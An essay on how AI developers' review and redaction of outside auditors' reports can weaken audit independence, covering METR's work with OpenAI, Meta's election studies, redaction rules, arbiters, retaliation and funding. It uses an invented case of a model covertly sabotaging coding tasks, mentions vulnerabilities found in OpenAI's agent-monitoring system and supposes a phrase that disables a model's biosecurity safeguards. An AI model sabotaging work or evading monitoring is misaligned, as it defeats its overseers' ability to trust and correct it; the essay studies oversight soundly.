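In a footnote, the Hugging Face investigators say that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They write that this dependence, and their worry about deterring future invitations, "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Readers can't tell from the report which judgement calls these were. The investigators may have accepted a redaction they could have contested, or chosen a milder word. They also praise OpenAI several times and say the exercise sets an "excellent precedent". Given the footnote, readers can't be sure how much of this praise is diplomacy, though it may be entirely sincere, since OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts when it had no obligation to share any.

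Cotra wrote more freely that week on her own blog, Planned Obsolescence. In a post she labelled as her personal view, she called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and "a major warning shot". This is weak evidence that the review softened the official report, because people usually write more bluntly on their blogs. METR also continued to speak about the incident elsewhere, and its president submitted written testimony on it to the US Senate on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*.

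METR depends on companies for access, which could explain the restraint. Money doesn't explain it, because METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and had recently raised commitments of around $71 million. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), whose weights anyone could download. An auditor that falls out with a developer can't read the internal transcripts of an unreleased model, though it can still test the developer's public products.

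There is a reasonable case for some restraint. If a harsh report led every developer to refuse outside investigators, the public would learn less in the long run than from a series of tactful reports. But this argument applies to every report, including one that should stop a release.

OpenAI later invited METR back. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. The published record doesn't show whether METR had no need to hold back in August or was invited back because it had held back.

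### Meta's 2020 election studies

A company can influence research even without a right to approve the results. Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics to study how its platforms affected political attitudes in the 2020 US election. The Bloomberg journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported that the academics took no money from the company and did not need its approval to publish. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

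Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta supplied virtually all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the research. The first studies came out in 2023, two years later than planned. The lead researchers attributed the delay to sorting and analysing the data. The Capitol riot of January 2021 had also extended the project.

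Wagner nevertheless argued in *Science* that the project should not be a model for others. As quoted by Tech Policy Press, he called the work rigorous and trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission from Meta". The academics got nearly everything they requested, but they could request only what they knew about. Wagner warned that outside researchers can't tell what they are missing about a company's data and code, and that the company has no clear incentive to tell them.

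A company can also stop permitting this kind of research, and then there are no findings to censor. A later article in Tech Policy Press complained that Meta had set up no such partnership for the 2024 election and had made its platforms harder for academics to study.

The results also did little to test whether Meta would tolerate unfavourable findings. According to Just Security, three of the first four studies found that subtle changes to features such as Facebook's algorithms did not significantly reduce polarisation over three months. Meta could accept that conclusion, just as OpenAI could accept METR's view of GPT-5.

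### Reports that never appear

A published report shows only that developer review did not block it. Suppose, in another invented example, that auditors complete ten evaluations, three of which find serious problems, and developers block two of those three. The public sees eight reports, only one of which finds serious problems, and concludes that about one model in eight has them, when the auditors found them in three of ten. The public could reach this conclusion even if every published report were completely accurate.

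The Hugging Face report was unfavourable, which makes it better evidence of OpenAI's tolerance of criticism than a favourable report would be. But the attack was already public before OpenAI reached its agreement with the investigators, and the company described it in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Suppressing the investigation would have looked terrible and hidden fairly little. A developer would find it much easier to suppress a finding that nobody outside the company suspected, such as the 12 sabotage transcripts.

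For its Frontier Risk Report of spring 2026, METR let each company withdraw silently at any time until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the published report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its private results. METR also mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some supporting details without a note. METR acknowledged that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

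Medicine has better evidence on this problem because ethics committees keep the plans, or protocols, of the clinical trials they approve. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement, approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company had the right to review or disapprove the manuscript. Only 39 placed no constraints on publication.

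The 86% figure combines a harmless right to read a draft with a power to block it, so it doesn't show how often companies could stop a paper or how often they did. But the protocols let the researchers count the trials that went unpublished. Of the 432 trials whose agreements they could read, 268 had led to a publication. The other 164 may have gone unpublished for many reasons, including dull results and a lack of time. Of the 268 published trials, 197 did not mention the agreement recorded in the protocol. METR's reports are better in this respect, since they tell readers about the developer's review.

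AI audits have no comparable archive. The list of METR's 15 evaluation reports includes only published ones. No public record shows how many evaluations developers and auditors have begun, so nobody can calculate what share were never published. Even the trial protocols would not have included questions that researchers decided not to propose because the company was sure to refuse.

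## Editorial independence and the right to publish damaging findings

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors editorial independence, and within weeks both were negotiating over what those assessors could publish. A company can do both without obviously breaking its promise, because "editorial independence" covers several powers and it can grant some and keep the rest.

An auditor with complete editorial independence decides which questions to ask, which methods to use, what to conclude, which evidence to print and when to publish. The table uses the invented sabotage audit to show what readers might get if the developer held just one of these powers.

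| Power the developer holds | Report that readers might get |
|---|---|
| Questions | An accurate count of how often the model openly refused tasks, with nothing about covert sabotage |
| Methods | "The search found 3 cases", because the developer insisted on a keyword search that misses the other 9 |
| Conclusions | "The model made 12 coding errors" |
| Evidence | A warning that the model sabotages its work, without the count or a transcript |
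| Timing | The full report, a year after the model's release |

Of the five reports, only the one on "coding errors" contains a statement the auditor believes is false. A promise not to change the auditor's conclusions would prevent that report but permit the other four.

Developers seem most willing to give up control of methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes one type of assessment in which outsiders test a safety claim with methods they develop and select themselves, and another in which they add to the developer's own testing capacity, more like extra staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which would also give auditors some control over what they investigate.

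An auditor can also protect its findings by publishing them separately. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

A right to publish doesn't oblige an auditor to publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. METR therefore asked people not to call that work an audit. An auditor with the right but not the responsibility to publish could still withhold a damaging finding in the hope of being invited back. A contract that required a public report on every completed assessment would make this harder and give the auditor a good reason to refuse a developer who asked it to stay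 quiet.

### Are review and independence compatible?

A developer can read and redact a report without taking away the auditor's independence if three premises hold: developers have real secrets, a reviewer can remove those secrets without altering the finding, and the auditor can tell readers what the report lost as a result.

Even people who want much stronger rights for auditors accept that developers can keep some information secret. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that evaluators issued on 18 September, allows redactions to protect intellectual property and several other interests. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations that assess AI models.

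The claim that a reviewer can remove secrets without altering the finding is true of many secrets. If the developer deletes the name of an internal tool from a sabotage transcript, readers can still see what the model did. The claim is much less convincing when the secret is the evidence of risk, like the sentence identifying the training reward that encouraged the sabotage. Without that sentence, auditors can still conclude that training was the cause, but readers have less reason to believe them.

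Invented numbers can illustrate how much less convincing a conclusion is without its evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that training encouraged the sabotage, and that auditors blame training in 80% of the cases where it is the cause and 20% of those where it isn't. After reading the bare conclusion that training was to blame, the reader should put the chance at about 31%. If the report also contained enough evidence for other experts to check, auditors would make fewer false claims of this kind. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the same conclusion should raise the reader's estimate to about 82%. Redacting the evidence therefore removes most of the conclusion's persuasive force, even if the developer leaves its wording unchanged.

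The auditor can explain how a redaction weakens the report, but a useful explanation may give away part of the secret. A rival who reads "We cannot name the training reward that caused the sabotage" learns to look at rewards. "We relied partly on non-public information" reveals nothing, but it doesn't help readers judge the conclusion. In both cases, readers have to take the auditor's word for how much the missing passage mattered.

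The argument might still hold if AI auditors were inspected as financial auditors are. Shareholders read a short opinion on a company's accounts and never see the auditor's working papers. They have some reason to trust the opinion because in the US the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

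Developer review is compatible with the auditor's editorial independence if someone independent of both can see the evidence that readers can't. Without such a person, readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the auditor much as they would have had to trust the developer without an audit.

Financial auditors also compare accounts with settled standards, so readers know roughly what their opinion means. AI auditors have no equivalent yet. Brundage and colleagues try to supply part of one with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the developer provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Stating the level would at least show readers how much the auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the developer.

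### Limits on what a developer may cut, and for how long

Current contracts let developers redact almost anything non-public. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, developers could redact only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety.

Under a closed list, the developer has to justify each cut on one of the listed grounds, which don't include embarrassment. It could no longer remove the figure "12 in 10,000" merely because the auditor obtained it from internal records. But a developer can stretch "intellectual property" to cover most facts about training, and the letter doesn't define "critical" or name anyone to decide what it means.

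Requiring the developer to make the smallest cut that protects the secret would help. If training rewarded the model for closing software tickets quickly, the auditor could write "a reward for speed" instead of deleting the whole sentence. If the developer still objected, it would have to explain why even the vaguer wording was dangerous.

A deadline stops a developer from blocking a report by not replying. For example, the developer might have 20 working days to propose redactions, after which the auditor could publish. The signatories ask for a "time-limited redaction process", but don't say how long it should last or what happens when the time runs out.

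A deadline for developer review works only alongside fixed grounds for redaction, because a developer could otherwise redact almost everything on the last day. The developer could also delay the start of the review by repeatedly supplying new data and asking the auditor to take it into account. A good rule can't simply forbid new data, since the extra transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation greatly improved the report. It could let the auditor choose between waiting for the data and publishing with a note that more exists.

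The auditor also needs its own copy of the draft. METR's staff at Anthropic work on company hardware, and an auditor in that position could have the legal right to publish after 20 days but no copy of the draft. The contract should therefore specify when the draft leaves the developer's systems and how the auditor will protect the passages still in dispute.

### Telling others what is missing

Some agreements already let auditors say that a developer made important redactions. A stricter rule would require auditors to disclose every redaction, with its place in the report, its length and the developer's stated reason. Readers could then notice patterns. For example, if 30 of a developer's 40 redactions were in the chapter on training, readers would know to trust that chapter least and could ask about it.

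The rule wouldn't cover changes that the auditor makes at the developer's request, such as replacing "sabotage" with "unexpected behaviour", because nothing has been redacted. Publishing the developer's comments with the auditor's replies would expose such changes, and a company might hesitate to ask for softer wording if the public could read the request. Some comments would contain secrets and need redaction under the same rules.

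A standard form would make it harder to leave out the terms of the review. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template in which auditors report how the review worked, who can see the results, how much access and time the auditors had, how they were chosen, and who paid. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), goes further and recommends maximum transparency as the default. Its aims include letting other evaluators repeat the work where feasible, which a heavily redacted report usually won't allow.

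#### An unredacted copy

The two-version reporting that Brundage and colleagues propose would give the whole report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The open letter similarly asks that evaluators have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other privileged oversight bodies. A regulator that received the whole sabotage report could compare the two versions and question the developer about the training reward without making the reward public.

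The auditor should send the unredacted copy directly to the regulator or the company's board, because the developer could edit the copy before forwarding it. A regulator may still lack the staff to understand the report or the legal power to act on it, and may face political pressure to leave the developer alone. A board has the power to act, but it shares the company's interest in avoiding bad publicity. The public still doesn't learn what the missing passages contained, so an unredacted copy is a poor substitute for a good public report.

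Copies also create security risks. Every regulator that stores a report on how to extract a model's weights is another target for thieves. Regulators could read the most dangerous passages at the developer's office instead of keeping copies of them.

### A neutral arbiter

Transluce can appeal a disputed redaction only within OpenAI's own organisation. A neutral arbiter between developer and auditor would read the disputed passage in confidence and decide whether to redact it.

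The arbiter would need to judge only the disputed passage. In the dispute over the training reward, the arbiter would ask whether the passage falls under one of the fixed grounds, whether vaguer wording would protect the secret, and whether readers could still understand the finding. A time limit of, say, ten days would prevent the developer from using the arbitration to delay the report.

The main difficulty is finding arbiters. They need to understand how companies train models well enough to recognise a trade secret, and most people with that knowledge have worked for a developer, hope to, or own shares in one. If the developer picks the arbiter, ambitious candidates have a reason to please developers. That reason would disappear if someone outside both organisations drew a name at random from a standing panel, though the panel's members would still come from a small field.

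The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could run such a panel, but this would extend its role. As they describe it, the body would discipline auditors for poor work, which would not stop a developer from redacting too much.

### Protection from retaliation

An auditor who wins a dispute over a report may lose the next contract. At a workshop in October 2024, the researcher Deb Raji named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the main barriers facing AI auditors, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). The signatories of the 2026 letter want protection for evaluators who choose reasonable methods, discover information or draw conclusions that are unflattering to the company. They call for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding mechanisms that assure evaluators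 of continued support after an unwelcome report.

A ban on lawsuits is fairly easy to write into a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", which legally protect good-faith research and auditing as long as the auditor follows established best practices. The condition matters because a developer must still be able to sue an auditor who sells the developer's model weights.

Protecting future access is much harder, because a developer that doesn't renew an agreement can always say that it wanted different expertise. A fixed term of several years, which the developer could end only for a serious breach, would protect the auditor until the term was nearly over. While writing its last report, the auditor would again fear not being invited back.

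#### The October dismissals at OpenAI

The letter's protections cover evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Its signatories ask for "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with relevant staff, but this is of little use if staff are afraid to be candid. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers around the start of October 2026 gave staff a reason to be afraid, whatever the facts of the case.

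The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI initially confirmed the dismissals without naming them. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

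Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to his posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, and OpenAI put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for spending months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

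Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in which they wrote that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

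OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It said it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising their contracts.

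Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, but companies normally keep employment matters private. A company also has to be able to dismiss someone who actually leaks secrets. Korbak's explanation of the motive is his inference.

OpenAI could publish what employees may tell an assessor and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. This could make its remaining staff less afraid of talking to assessors, and OpenAI would not have to discuss the case.

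An earlier open letter came closer to protecting staff. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information" once other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). That would protect whistleblowers as a last resort, but an engineer answering an auditor's routine questions needs protection before anything has failed.

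### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Signatories of the 2026 letter would bar developers from owning or governing their evaluators, from doing other significant business with them, and from making any payment depend on the findings. These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose its evaluator, pay it a fixed fee and switch to a more lenient one the next year.

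Brundage and colleagues address this with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit work in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

One such way is a common fund that developers would pay into according to their size, with an independent board assigning the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites TÜV, the German inspection organisations, as an encouraging precedent. TÜV began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The insurance matters in that example because an inspector whose association pays for explosions has a good reason to report a cracked boiler. Paying AI auditors from a fund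 would remove their incentive to please the developer, but it would not give them an incentive to find faults.

A fund could also fail if developers chose its board or if only a few organisations were capable of the work. It would also be weaker if developers controlled which staff worked on an audit. Mother Jones reports that in many of the November assessments OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. A developer with that power could accept an assigned auditor but reject its most critical employee.

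#### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The Forum has also written a standard, AEF-1, with more detailed rules and a checklist for evaluators to complete. The letter lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the standard's early adopters. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

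*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these rules have serious gaps. The checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's examples include a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

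He also found that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, although the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. His source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist question required, but another evaluator might not.

The rule against financial control has another gap. It covers only the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations use a stricter rule when they write medical guidelines. A panel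 member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's criticism is strongest on the checklist's specific questions. An evaluator reading the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts in good faith could take it to cover a recent job or a pending offer. But evaluators have the same motive to read it narrowly that developers have to read "trade secret" broadly, so the standard should include explicit questions about both cases. He also points out that AEF-1 can't remove the influence of future access.

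Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), questions whether the Forum is the right body to write such rules. He describes its twelve member organisations as closely tied to one another, to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. The Forum's chair is also Transluce's head of governance, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Shared funders and former colleagues don't show that any finding was wrong. But evaluators wrote the rules on their own independence, and they object to roughly the same arrangement when developers write the rules on safety.

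### Duties on developers and rights for auditors

Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies that build the most powerful models could dictate how outsiders examine them. Legislation can help by imposing a duty on the developer, such as to publish a safety report, or by giving the auditor a right, such as to publish findings that a contract would otherwise keep secret.

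Requiring the developer to publish audit results does little to help an auditor publish a damaging finding. Suppose a law required the developer in the invented case to publish a summary of every outside audit. The developer could write that auditors "found no problem in 99.88% of transcripts", and the contract could still forbid the auditor from explaining what happened in the other 0.12%.

Developers can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its transparency chapter requires signatories to keep documentation of their models up to date and preserve it for at least ten years after release. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and provide companies that build on the model with the information they need, normally within 14 days. The Code only recommends releasing the documentation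 to the public, so a developer can fulfil these duties without publishing anything. An auditor also can't rely on them to publish a report.

The Code also provides for evaluations by organisations outside the developer, so what counts as independent is a practical question for regulators. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications such evaluators should have (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It has since presented a report on the resulting workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission).

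Any AI safety law, including US state laws such as California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, can be examined by separating the duties it imposes from the rights it grants. A law can set strict requirements for the developer's report and still leave the auditor's freedom to speak to the contract between them. An auditor therefore needs to know whose report must be published, who may redact it and on what grounds, who receives the full version, and whether the auditor may publicly contradict the developer.

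### Three hard cases

#### A finding that reveals a training method

An auditor might conclude that a particular reward taught the model to sabotage its work, and the developer might rightly call that reward a trade secret. A fixed list of grounds for objecting to publication doesn't settle this dispute, because intellectual property is on the list.

The safeguards can still improve the result. An arbiter could refuse to let the whole passage be deleted and approve the wording "a reward for speed" instead. If that still revealed too much, the auditor could say only that all 12 cases shared one unnamed type of reward. The auditor would mark the cut in the report and explain that the conclusion about the cause depends heavily on the removed detail. A regulator would receive the full version and could check whether the developer had changed the reward.

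Other developers, some of whom may be using the same reward, would still lose a useful warning. An expiry date on the redaction would help them eventually. Training secrets lose value as methods change, so the developer could be required to release the passage after a year or show the arbiter why it should still be withheld. The letter's phrase "time-limited redaction process" could mean this, although it more likely refers to the time allowed for review. A year is a long wait in a fast-moving industry, and until then the public couldn't fully check the conclusion.

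#### A finding about a model that is never released

Suppose the developer cancels the model's launch because of the sabotage. It argues that no customer was ever at risk and that publication would punish it for being careful. This argument deserves an answer, because a developer that expects bad publicity from every abandoned model may show auditors fewer models.

But the developer's own staff may have used the model for months, and the developer may train its next model with the same methods. The public also has an interest in how often companies build models that they don't dare to release. None of the letter's five grounds covers a fact merely because it concerns an unreleased model, so the auditor could publish the count of 12 and withhold the model's name and planned launch date, which may be genuine commercial secrets.

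The waiting period before publication should run from the day the developer receives the draft. If a contract instead allows publication "30 days after release", the period never starts for a cancelled model. The EU Code's ten-year period for keeping documentation also runs from a model's release, so it offers no guide for cancelled models.

This case is the easiest of the three to settle in principle, because the secret can be cleanly separated from the finding. But current contracts handle it badly. An arbiter applying Transluce's terms, which bar publishing results about internal models, would have to side with OpenAI.

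#### A finding that describes an unfixed security hole

Suppose an auditor discovers a short phrase that switches off a released model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The auditor and the developer would both want to withhold the phrase, but they may disagree about whether to mention that it exists.

Software security offers a model in which a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately, gives the company a fixed period to repair it and then publishes. At the 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker describes, Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, argued that discovering weaknesses in AI systems is very similar to discovering them in software. Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA wanted both kinds of weakness handled in much the same way.

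An auditor could follow this practice by telling the developer about a serious weakness immediately and announcing within days that it exists, without publishing how to exploit it. Customers could then take precautions. If even this announcement would prompt attackers to look for the phrase, the auditor could delay it until the developer repairs the weakness, for perhaps 90 days at most. The auditor should tell a regulator immediately, because other developers' models may have the same weakness.

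The comparison with software fails when nobody knows how to repair the model. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but retraining a model may block one dangerous phrase and leave a hundred similar ones working. An automatic publication deadline would then make a phrase public while it still worked. With no deadline, the developer could keep selling an unsafe model and hold back the finding for as long as it failed to fix the problem.

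The rule should therefore treat the warning and the instructions separately. The deadline would apply to the warning, and the developer could not extend it. An arbiter could keep the phrase secret for as long as it remained dangerous, reviewing the decision every few months. Readers would learn that the developer had known about the weakness for 90 days and was still selling the model, which is the damaging part of the finding.
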